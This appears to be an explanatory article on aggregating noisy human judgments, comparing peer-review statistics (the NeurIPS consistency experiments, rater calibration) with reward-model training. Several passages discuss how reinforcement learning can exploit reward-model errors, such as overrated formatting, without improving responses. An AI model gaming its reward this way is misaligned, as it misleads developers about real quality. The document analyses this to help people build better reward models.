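# What Peer Review Research Teaches About Aggregating Noisy Human Judgments for Reward Models

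## How peer review and reward modelling turn judgments into scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's response by predicting how much people would prefer it. Developers train it on human judgments, mostly choices between two responses, and then use it to train or steer a language model. In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers so that a journal or conference can decide what to publish. Both rely on many raters (reviewers or paid annotators) who each see a small part of the material, and someone has to turn their opinions into scores. The raters often disagree. Researchers have spent decades measuring that disagreement in peer review and trying to correct for it, and some of what they learned may help people who build reward models.

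### The review process

Much of the recent evidence comes from large machine-learning conferences. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rejoinder* that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, and that papers at such conferences usually receive three to five scores each. On the ICML (2026) form, reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Authors reply to the reviews, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may revise their reviews.

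The decision then passes to an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers. ICML (2026) asks area chairs to check that each paper has four qualified reviewers, to secure at least three good reviews, and to recommend acceptance or rejection based on the content of those reviews and not only on average scores. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, describes consensus among reviewers as valuable but not mandatory. Its reviewers use the same form for every paper, but the criteria don't mean the same thing for each one. For example, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers not to penalize a theory paper for lacking experiments.

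The score is only one input to the decision, but it is influential because the review website displays the average prominently. Su and colleagues call peer review "an estimation problem before it is a decision problem" and treat the average score as a noisy estimate of the paper's latent quality, the unobserved value that the scores are supposed to measure.

### The reward-model pipeline

Reward modelling starts when a language model generates two responses to a prompt and a rater chooses the better one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers ask for choices because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label records only which response the rater liked more, so the chosen response may still be bad or wrong.

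Raters often give more detail than training uses. Many interfaces offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice. Raters for *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions using a web browser, followed a long comparison procedure, but its developers trained only on the final comparison rating and merged "much better" with "better".

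The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The model gives the probability of the observed choice as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all labelled pairs. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 0.88; the loss is then 0.13 when the rater picks A and 2.13 when the rater picks B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how, in practice, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new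 one that produces a single number.

Only differences in reward matter under this loss, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss favors a smaller reward gap between the two responses. If four raters judge the same pair and three choose A, a model that can fit that pair exactly will learn a gap of $\log 3$, about 1.1, because $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75. The gap would be the same whether the fourth rater misread the question or had a considered objection to A.

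Developers can then generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, or they can use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, training may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without improving the responses.

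### A common measurement model

Statisticians who work on review scores often begin with an additive model:

$$y_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$, and $q_i$ is the item's latent quality. The offset $b_j$ is the rater's strictness or leniency, which is the same for every item the rater sees. The residual $e_{ij}$ is the rest of the score, which is specific to this rater's view of this item.

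In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model of this form to roughly 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014, whose program they had chaired. The scores ran from 1 to 10. With 1,678 papers and 1,474 reviewers, the model has more unknowns than data points, so they treated each term as a draw from a Gaussian distribution and estimated the three variances. These were 1.28 for latent quality, 0.24 for the offsets and 1.27 for the residual. The offsets, which measure reviewer strictness, therefore account for about 9% of the variance, and quality and the residual for about 46% each.

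The model does not fully justify the names of its terms. Cortes and Lawrence call the residual subjective opinion rather than mere error, since it may come from a reviewer's expertise or perspective. In practice, $q_i$ is the part of the score that a paper's reviewers have in common. If they all overrate papers with impressive notation, the fitted "quality" of those papers goes up.

The residuals may also not be independent. The fitted variances imply that single scores from two reviewers, once corrected for offset, should correlate at 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence compare that figure with the 0.55 they observed between two separate committees. But the 0.55 is a correlation between committee averages, and the same variances imply about 0.75 for averages over three reviewers. One possible explanation for the lower observed correlation is that reviewers on the same committee share something besides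 the paper's quality, perhaps because they discussed the paper.

The additive model and the Bradley-Terry model are close relatives. When one rater judges both A and B, the difference between the two scores is

$$y_{Aj} - y_{Bj} = (q_A - q_B) + (e_{Aj} - e_{Bj}).$$

The rater's offset cancels, so if the difference between the residuals follows a logistic distribution, the probability that the rater prefers A is exactly $\sigma(q_A - q_B)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with latent quality in place of reward. A pairwise choice therefore removes a rater's overall strictness without any correction, but not differences in how sharply raters respond to quality. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models these differences with a variant of Bradley-Terry that includes a parameter $\theta_a$ for the annotator's behavior. At $\theta_a = 1$ the choices follow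 the ideal model, and at $\theta_a = 0$ the annotator labels at random. The standard loss in effect sets $\theta_a$ to 1 for every rater.

### Five sources of disagreement

Disagreement is common in both peer review and reward modelling. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a second, independent review would have changed about half of the list of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters who produced training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each pair of responses, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs (Jha, *Whose Gold?*, 2026). These rates come from different tasks and labelling schemes, so they do not rank the datasets by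 quality, and they do not show why the raters disagreed.

The invented scores below distinguish five reasons. Response A is short and accurate. Response B is longer and friendlier but contains a mistake. Suppose their latent qualities are 7 and 5 out of 10, so three perfect raters would all give A a 7 and B a 5.

| Source | Scores for A (raters 1, 2, 3) | Scores for B (raters 1, 2, 3) | Choices | What would identify it |
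|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 8, 5, 8 | 5, 6, 4 | A, B, A | The same raters scatter differently on a second try |
| Miscalibration | 7, 7, 5 | 5, 5, 3 | A, A, A | Rater 3 is two points lower on every item |
| Commensuration bias | 7, 7, 5 | 5, 5, 7 | A, A, B | All three agree on accuracy and on tone, but rater 3 gives tone more weight |
| Shared bias | 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7 | B, B, B | Only a check from outside the group |
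| Difference in values | 7, 7, 5 | 5, 5, 7 | A, A, B | Rater 3 wants something else from an answer and can defend it |

Random error comes from causes such as lapses of attention or passing moods, and averaging over more raters reduces it. Miscalibration is a difference in how raters turn the same opinion into a number. The example shows a constant offset, but a rater may also use only the middle of the scale, and the additive model needs a slope that multiplies $q_i$ to represent that. Commensuration bias arises later, when a rater combines several criteria into one overall score. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, measure it as the gap between a reviewer's overall rating and the rating that reviewers as a group would give to the same criteria scores.

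Shared bias produces no disagreement within the group. The table includes it because unanimity can hide it and because disagreement appears when someone compares the group's judgments with another group's or with the facts.

The commensuration and values rows contain identical numbers but differ in what the raters were supposed to do. A conference can reasonably want all its papers judged by one weighting of the criteria, and a reviewer who departs from it makes a paper's outcome depend on who happens to review it. Users of a general-purpose assistant have not agreed to a single weighting. If rater 3 cares about a friendly tone and other users do too, the assumed qualities of 7 and 5 are one group's opinion, and no single number is right for everyone.

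Binary preference data would retain only the column of choices. Miscalibration disappears, which is an advantage. But random error, commensuration bias and a difference in values all produce a two-to-one vote, so the Bradley-Terry loss would fit the same reward gap to each, $\log 2$ or about 0.69. Shared bias produces a unanimous vote for the worse response.

### Differences that decide what transfers

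Conference reviewers judge so few papers that it is hard to learn anything about an individual reviewer. At NeurIPS 2014, most had four papers and none had more than five. Cortes and Lawrence's variance estimates imply that an offset estimated from four scores would have a standard error of 0.56 points, even if the true quality of all four papers were known. That estimate would be mostly noise, because offsets have a standard deviation of 0.49 points across reviewers. With 200 scores, the standard error would fall to 0.08 points.

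A single annotator can make hundreds of comparisons. About 40 contractors supplied the human data for InstructGPT, and a team of that size would need only 250 comparisons each to produce 10,000. Methods that fail at conferences because each reviewer scores too few papers may therefore work better on preference data. The gain is smaller than the number of comparisons suggests, partly because a binary choice carries less information than a score. Comparing two responses also cancels out the rater's general leniency or harshness, which is the easiest trait to estimate, and leaves only the harder ones.

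Peer review, however, often collects more judgments per item than reward modelling does. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, collected 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions in 2026 by Kitch and Shah's count, or just under four each. Many preference pairs get a single label. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, each conversation has one participant, so no two raters judge the same item, as Jha points out. Some datasets do have several labels per pair, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) draws on four public ones. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark, used three annotators per example for its free-form responses. But when a pair has only one label, one cannot tell from its record whether a second rater would have agreed.

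How much this matters depends on how the judgments are used. A committee decides on each paper separately, so if three careless reviewers get a good paper rejected, errors on other papers can't make up for it. A reward model fits one function to all the pairs at once, so unrelated mistakes on different pairs can cancel out. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models in production, reports a direct test. Three annotators judged each pair for how engaging the responses were, and the developers trained reward models either on all three labels or on one label drawn at random. The extra labels gave no visible benefit in training. On test pairs with annotator agreement, one kind of reward model reached 70.6% accuracy with all the labels and 71.0% with the random one, and the other kind reached 72.1% and 72.5%. This is one company's data on one kind of preference, but it suggests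 that the case for several reviewers per paper does not carry over directly to training pairs.

Generalization can also spread raters' mistakes. If a mistake recurs whenever a response has some recognizable feature, it does not cancel out, and the reward model learns it and applies it to responses that no rater has seen. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found an 89.5% preference for structured responses in its tests of reward models and LLM judges (language models that rate or compare items in place of people), and linked such skews to the training data. An area chair can discount a review that shows the reviewer liked a paper for its formatting. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't allow this correction, because the loss uses only raters' choices and not their reasons.

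Neither field can simply look up the right answer. Cortes and Lawrence state that no ground truth exists for which papers a conference should accept. They warn against using consistency as a substitute, because two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and be wrong. In reward modelling, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early work on training language models this way, acknowledges that its comparisons lack an "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two outputs are similar. A rater may also reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Some reward modelling tasks do have answers that can be checked. In mathematics, for example, developers can check the final answer and build the preference pair from the result. Peer review has later citations, which are a much weaker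 check on quality.

### Tested lessons and analogies

Few researchers have tested a method from peer review on preference data. Kitch and Shah relate their work to research on learning from human feedback, but their real-world data are hotel ratings and paper reviews, and they note that the feedback research they discuss mostly starts from comparisons, while they start from scores. The link between the fields is therefore mostly inferred from the similarity of the measurement problem, and any of the differences in workload, repetition and use can invalidate that inference.

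From here on, we use two terms to describe the evidence. "Tested on preference data" means that someone tried the method, or measured the effect, on human choices or ratings of model responses. "By analogy" means that the evidence comes from peer review or another rating task, and that applying it to reward models is an inference. For example, the *CharacterFlywheel* comparison of one label with three is tested on preference data. The expectation that annotators' longer records will make their individual habits easier to estimate is so far supported only by analogy.

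## Arbitrariness when the raters are redrawn

Repeating the process on the same item with different raters is the most direct way to find out how much a decision depends on the raters. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021. Both experiments measured arbitrariness, the probability that a new set of reviewers would reject a paper that the first set accepted.

### The two NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, about 10%, and split the program committee into two halves that reviewed those papers independently. *The NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2022) reports that four papers dropped out. The two committees disagreed on 43 of the remaining 166.

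In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the larger repeat described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They again duplicated a random 10% of submissions, assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random between the two copies. The committees did not know that a second copy existed. They ended up disagreeing on 203 of the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when the first reviews went out.

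| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both drew lots | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Arbitrariness | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Arbitrariness if both drew lots | 73.8% | 77.3% |

Two committees that reject most papers will agree on most papers even if they choose at random, so a disagreement rate of 23% is less modest than it sounds. If each committee accepts a fraction $p$ of papers by independent lottery, they will disagree on $2p(1-p)$ of all papers, and a paper that one committee accepts has a $1-p$ chance of rejection by the other. In 2021 each committee accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, so a lottery would have produced the 35.1% disagreement rate and 77.3% rejection rate in the table.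 The real committees disagreed 35% less often than the lottery would have, but about half of the accepted papers would still have changed on a rerun.

The organizers of the 2021 experiment asked authors to answer the two sets of reviews independently but could not enforce this, and some authors said they would write a detailed response only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented on that copy alone. This could inflate disagreement, since only one committee reads a defense of the paper. The conference accepted only two of those 50 papers, so these cases can explain few of the 203 disagreements. Authors who answered both committees but put less effort into one response are harder to spot. Each committee accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, compared with 25.8% for papers outside the experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the authors'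 behavior may account for the gap.

### Why the first estimates for 2014 were higher

Early commentators on the 2014 experiment put its arbitrariness nearer 60% than 50%. They had the right number of disagreements but the wrong number of acceptances. If the two committees accept papers at the same rate $p$ and disagree on a fraction $d$ of them, arbitrariness is

$$a = \frac{d}{2p}.$$

Price (2014), in *The NIPS Experiment*, assumed that each committee had kept to the conference's target acceptance rate of 22.5%, or 37 or 38 of the 166 papers. Dividing the 21 or 22 papers that each committee accepted and the other rejected by that number gives 57%. John Langford, who proposed the name "arbitrariness" in Communications of the ACM, used a disagreement rate of 26% and an acceptance rate of 22%, which give 59%, reported as "~60%". The committees actually exceeded their target, accepting 44 and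 43 papers, so arbitrariness is 43 out of 87, or 49.4%. Lawrence gives 49.5% because he averages two rounded percentages.

The 2014 sample was also small. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 19.2% to 32.6% for the 2014 disagreement rate and 20.2% to 25.8% for the 2021 rate. The two experiments are therefore compatible with no change in the disagreement rate, although submissions grew more than fivefold between them.

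Huang also tried to estimate arbitrariness without duplicating any reviews. He fitted a model of latent quality and reviewer noise to 134,912 public ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the years. When Huang checked the method against NeurIPS 2021, excluding withdrawn papers, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, while the real figure was 26.6%. One likely reason is that the public scores date from after the discussion, when reviewers have moved toward each other, so the model counts some of that convergence as agreement about quality. Reliability estimates from annotators who can see each other's labels could be too high for the same reason.

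### What the committees disagreed about

Cortes and Lawrence call half of the variation in the 2014 scores subjective. This variation need not come from carelessness, and a follow-up survey in 2021 supports that view. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of disputed papers the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by the original decision. The chair thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

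On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. A reader who saw only one set of reviews would have thought these decisions the most reliable. Even when committees reach the same decision, they seldom give the same reasons. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared individual claims across the two sets of reviews for duplicated papers that the conference accepted. For one claim in eight, the other committee made exactly the same claim, and for about one in three, it made a loosely matching one.

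Later citations offer a rough outside check. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers seven years later and found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citation counts. They also found 680 of the 1,264 papers that the conference had not accepted, and among these, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

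Part of this contrast would arise even if the scores were equally informative at every level, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. Suppose scores and citations are normally distributed and correlate at 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. We should therefore expect a weak correlation among accepted papers, but its complete absence suggests that reviewers had trouble telling the top papers apart. Citations also depend on visibility and fashion, so they can't establish which papers deserved acceptance.

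### Agreement in grant review

Studies of grant review usually report the reliability of a score as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between applications. It is 1 if the score depends only on the application and 0 if it does not depend on the application.

The largest recent study is by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, who analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average intraclass correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders. For single reviewers, they cite earlier figures of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging over $k$ reviewers raises a reliability of $R$ to

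$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R},$$

so at these values a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

These figures depend heavily on which applications a study includes. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) point out that several studies with low reliabilities used only a restricted range of applications, such as the top 18%. They note that an analysis of two full sets found reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.64 for averages over several reviewers. Reviewers who can tell a strong proposal from a weak one may still be unable to rank the strong ones. By analogy, if both responses in every preference pair come from the same capable model, raters should agree less often than they would on pairs of very unequal quality, even if they are just as careful.

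Schmaling and Gallo also tested whether the same raters would give the same scores twice. They had 605 experienced reviewers score short summaries of invented proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. Each analysis covered a single summary, so the correlation between the two rounds shows how much of the difference between reviewers persisted. Averaged over six scores, it was 0.52 for a proposal without weaknesses and between 0.31 and 0.47 for three proposals with weaknesses. About half or more of the difference between reviewers therefore did not persist. The groups for the weaker proposals had only 26 to 30 reviewers each, so those figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between two people would also appear between two scores from the same person.

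### Agreement in preference data

For a preference label, the counterpart to arbitrariness is the probability that a second rater would reverse it. At InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement, a second rater would have reversed about 27% of the labels, compared with 50% for coin flips. The disagreement expected by chance depends on how many answers the form offers and whether it allows ties, so the 50.1% disagreement between MultiPref's experts does not mean they were guessing.

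Peer review has a comparable pairwise figure. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions at 46 conferences to compare how independent reviewers would order pairs of papers. They agreed on 61.0% of pairs. If scores are normally distributed and ties play no part, the agreement rate and the correlation $\rho$ between two raters' score differences have a simple relation:

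$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

An agreement of 61.0% corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, and InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.65. By this rough conversion, InstructGPT's raters were considerably more consistent than conference reviewers.

Part of the gap arises because the reviewers' figure is based on scores from different people, so a strict reviewer on one paper and a lenient one on the other can reverse the order. This can't happen when one annotator compares two responses. But the effect is small if the 2014 variances are typical, since they imply 65% agreement with the reviewers' offsets included and 67% without. Most of the gap must have other causes, perhaps the difficulty of judging a research paper or how far apart the items are in quality.

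The agreement rate alone does not show why labels flip. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* includes a model in which an annotator sometimes judges a pair properly and otherwise picks at random. An agreement rate of 72.6% would fit annotators who judge two thirds of the pairs properly and always agree when both do, or annotators who judge every pair properly but split 84 to 16 on each. Better supervision would help only in the first case, since the disagreement in the second may not be error.

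### Why selectivity raises arbitrariness

Conferences often respond to a large increase in submissions by accepting a smaller share of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues used their duplicated papers to estimate how this affects arbitrariness. Area chairs had marked which of their decisions could move up or down a category, so the organizers could recompute the result for stricter and looser thresholds. The strictest threshold keeps only the papers a committee chose for a talk or a "spotlight".

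| Share accepted | Arbitrariness | If both drew lots | Predicted from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 40% |
| 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 49% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 55% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 74% |

The last column is calculated from one number, the 0.586 correlation that Beygelzimer and colleagues found between the two committees' final average scores. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed and that each committee simply accepts its highest-scoring papers.

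The calculation also shows why arbitrariness rises as the acceptance rate falls. A paper that scores well usually owes part of its score to luck, which is unlikely to recur with a second committee. With a correlation of 0.586, the paper's expected distance above the average shrinks to 58.6% of what it was. At an acceptance rate of 22.7%, the cutoff is 0.75 standard deviations above the average and the typical accepted paper scores 1.33. Its expected score on a rerun is 0.78, almost exactly at the cutoff, so its chance of being accepted again is close to 50%. At an acceptance rate of 3.1%, the cutoff is 1.87 and the typical accepted paper scores 2.26, but its expected score on a rerun is only 1.32, far below the cutoff.

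The selection of talks and spotlights was even more arbitrary than expected from the scores. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers and had only three in common, compared with about seven in the calculation. The difference could be due to chance because the numbers are small, but chairs also considered things that scores don't capture, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

Hannah Bast's *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* reports the same pattern in a smaller experiment, in which two committees of 12 people reviewed all 51 submissions to one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms in 2018. At an acceptance rate of 24%, 58% of the accepted papers overlapped, which is an arbitrariness of 42%. If each committee had taken only its top 10%, the overlap would have dropped to 40%. The committees agreed much more on the weakest papers. One found 20 clear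 rejects and the other 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. But of the nine papers that were clear accepts for one committee, the other rejected four.

### Picking the best of 16 responses

Generating 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward is like running a conference with a 6.25% acceptance rate. Suppose the responses' true quality $q$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is $s = q + e$, where the error $e$ is independent of quality and has the same variance. Half of the variance in scores then comes from quality, so the reliability is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

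The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.5$. Its expected quality is the score multiplied by the reliability, $0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.25$. The winner is well above average, but its expected quality is only half its score. A perfect scorer would have picked a response with a quality of 1.77 on average.

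The overstatement grows with the number of responses. With 4 responses, the winner's score is about 1.5 and its quality is about 0.7. With 64, its score is about 3.3 and its quality about 1.7. In this model, choosing from more responses always improves the result, but a developer who judges progress by the reward will think the improvement is twice as large as it really is.

Selection can be highly arbitrary and still work. A second scorer with the same reliability and independent errors would pick a different winner from the same 16 responses roughly three times out of four, but its winner would also have an expected quality of 1.25, so users would be no worse off on average. The loss comes from both scorers falling short of a perfect one, whose winner would be better by about 0.5 on average. Arbitrariness matters more in peer review, because an author cares a great deal which of two equally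 good papers a conference accepts, while someone who wants a good answer has no reason to care which of two equally good responses the system returns.

These numbers assume normal, independent errors, and applying them to reward models is by analogy. Their weakest point is the independence of the errors.

### Fixed errors and redrawn errors

An author whose paper gets three unsympathetic reviewers can submit it elsewhere and get different ones, so one committee's errors need not carry over to the next. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than a third of the papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. Cortes and Lawrence argue that inconsistent errors can be preferable to consistent ones, and the chance to get new reviewers is one reason.

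A trained reward model gives the score $\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$, where $r$ is the reward it should give and $\varepsilon$, its error, is a fixed function of the prompt and the response. Scoring the same response again gives the same number, so its arbitrariness on a simple rerun is zero. This is not evidence of quality, as the earlier example of committees that count references showed. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of LLM judges decided on papers more consistently than the human committees at NeurIPS, but the comparison included reruns of the same model. Consistency across reruns may mean only that a judge repeats its mistakes.

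The best-of-16 calculation can still hold when errors are fixed, because each new prompt brings 16 new responses, and if their errors are unrelated, they behave across many prompts like fresh draws. The calculation fails when errors are tied to a recurring feature, such as the structured formatting that reward models have been found to overrate. Suppose a feature appears in 2% of responses and adds 5 points to the reward without making the response any better. The chance that at least one candidate has the feature is 28% with 16 candidates and 73% with 64. A response with the feature will usually win, although on average it is little better than one picked at random, so choosing from more candidates can make the result worse.

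Reinforcement learning worsens the problem. Each round of training makes high-reward responses more likely, including those whose reward was high by mistake, so the next round starts with more of them. If the feature rises from 2% of responses to 20%, 97% of sets of 16 responses will contain it. Authors can also learn what reviewers like and write accordingly, but they get a handful of reviews a year, from changing reviewers, while a language model in training can receive many thousands of scores from the same reward model.

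The closest counterpart to the NeurIPS experiment would therefore redraw the annotators, not just rerun the model. Two separate groups would label the same pairs, developers would train one reward model on each set of labels, and both models would choose from the same 16 responses. The models would tend to choose differently when a mistake came from only one group's labels, but they would agree when both groups had made the same mistake.

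## Miscalibration and how to correct for it

When a new committee reviews a paper, the result depends partly on whether its members happen to be strict. Strictness is a fairly simple habit, so it should be possible to estimate it and subtract it from the scores. Cortes and Lawrence report that NeurIPS program chairs have tried to do this since at least 2005. The benefit to a conference is small, mainly because each reviewer scores so few papers. Annotators have longer rating records, and a recent method uses them to correct their ratings of model responses.

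### Why a plain average is biased

If every rater scored every item, a strict rater would lower all the averages by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. But reviewers and annotators each score only a few of the items, so an item's plain average is biased by who happened to score it, as Kuhlisch, Roos and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Statistical Approach to Calibrating the Scores of Biased Reviewers*. In this invented example, rater 1 is one point too strict, rater 3 is one point too lenient, and there is no other error.

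| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Plain average | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | – | 5.5 | 6 |
| C | – | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

B is a full point better than C, but they tie because the strict rater scored B and the lenient one scored C. The effect was smaller at NeurIPS 2014, where offsets had a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The average of three reviewers' offsets would have a standard deviation of 0.28, so the scores of two equally good papers with different reviewers would typically differ by about 0.4 points because of reviewer strictness alone.

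Leniency that all raters share is less harmful. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) compared 13,674 reviews with the guidelines of NIPS (now NeurIPS). Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity. Under the guidelines, only the top 30% of submissions should have received a 3 or higher, but nearly 60% of scores were that high. Only the top 3% should have received a 4 or higher, but 10% to 16% of scores were that high, depending on the criterion.

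Shah and colleagues suggest that many submissions may have been good that year, or that the reviewers were poorly calibrated. A good year can explain the result only if reviewers were comparing the papers with those of earlier years, since 60% of submissions can't be in the top 30%. If every reviewer had been generous by the same amount, the ranking would not have changed. Scores become hard to compare when some reviewers follow the guideline and others do not, because a 3 then means "top 30%" from one person and "about average" from another. We can't tell from the totals how often this happened.

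A common remedy is to subtract each rater's own average from that rater's scores. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) objects that one rater's items may really be better than another's. With the 2014 variances, a reviewer's average over four papers estimates the offset with an error variance of $(1.28+1.27)/4 = 0.64$, because the average also reflects the quality of those papers and the four residuals. Assuming that every reviewer has an offset of zero gives an error variance of only 0.24. Subtracting the average would therefore add more error than it removes until a reviewer had scored about 11 papers.

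*Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) reports a more favorable result from a simulation with 100 reviewers, 100 papers and three scores per paper. The simulated reviewers differed in both slope and offset. Subtracting each reviewer's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation of their three scores reduced the error significantly. This can happen when reviewers differ a lot in calibration and their papers differ less in quality, but the 2014 estimates suggest the opposite for NeurIPS.

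### Fitting the additive model

A better method estimates the items' quality and the raters' offsets together. MacKay and colleagues trace it to R. A. Fisher, who used the same additive model for crop trials. The simplest version chooses the values of $q_i$ and $b_j$ that minimize the sum of $(y_{ij}-q_i-b_j)^2$ over all scores. At the minimum,

$$\hat q_i = \text{average over raters of } (y_{ij}-\hat b_j), \qquad \hat b_j = \text{average over items of } (y_{ij}-\hat q_i).$$

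An item's quality is the average of its corrected scores, and a rater's offset is the average gap between that rater's scores and the quality of the items. Each estimate depends on the other, but one can start with offsets of zero and update the two estimates in turn. In the example above, the first round gives qualities of 7, 5.5 and 5.5, and offsets of −0.75, 0 and 0.75. The second gives qualities of 7, 5.88 and 5.13. Further rounds converge on the true values of 7, 6 and 5.

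The method also requires the offsets to sum to zero, because otherwise adding a constant to every quality and subtracting it from every offset would fit the scores equally well. It needs enough overlap between raters too, which the section on comparing scores from different pools of raters discusses.

MacKay and colleagues tested the method in a simulation in which 15 assessors scored 3,000 items out of 100. Its errors were 60% to 80% as large as those of plain averaging. With two or three assessors per item, its average error was about 6 points, which plain averaging reached only with more than six assessors per item. The conditions were much more favorable than a conference's, because each assessor scored 400 items even with two assessors per item, and the assessors' offsets varied as much as the items' quality. That number of items per assessor is realistic for annotators, though.

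Their second test shows that a correction can change many outcomes even when the data give little reason to prefer it. The test used slightly altered data from a university's grant competition, in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals, with two scores per proposal. The model estimated 53 independent values from these 86 scores. By its estimates, the assessors ranged from 21 points too strict to 15 points too lenient. Correcting for this would have changed four of the ten winners, and a version that also used the assessors' stated confidence would have changed five. A statistical comparison of the three methods slightly favored plain averaging, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

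The version that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS 2014 estimates only the overall mean and the three variances. The pattern of the scores identifies the variances, because under the model any two scores have one of these covariances:

- Two reviewers' scores for the same paper share its quality, so their covariance is the variance of quality.
- One reviewer's scores for two papers share the offset, so their covariance is the variance of the offsets.
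- Scores with neither a paper nor a reviewer in common have a covariance of zero.

A single score's variance is the sum of all three variances. Let $y$ be the list of about 6,000 scores, $\mu$ their mean and $K$ the table of covariances. The fit chooses the variances that maximize the log-likelihood, which is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log|K| - \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^\top K^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

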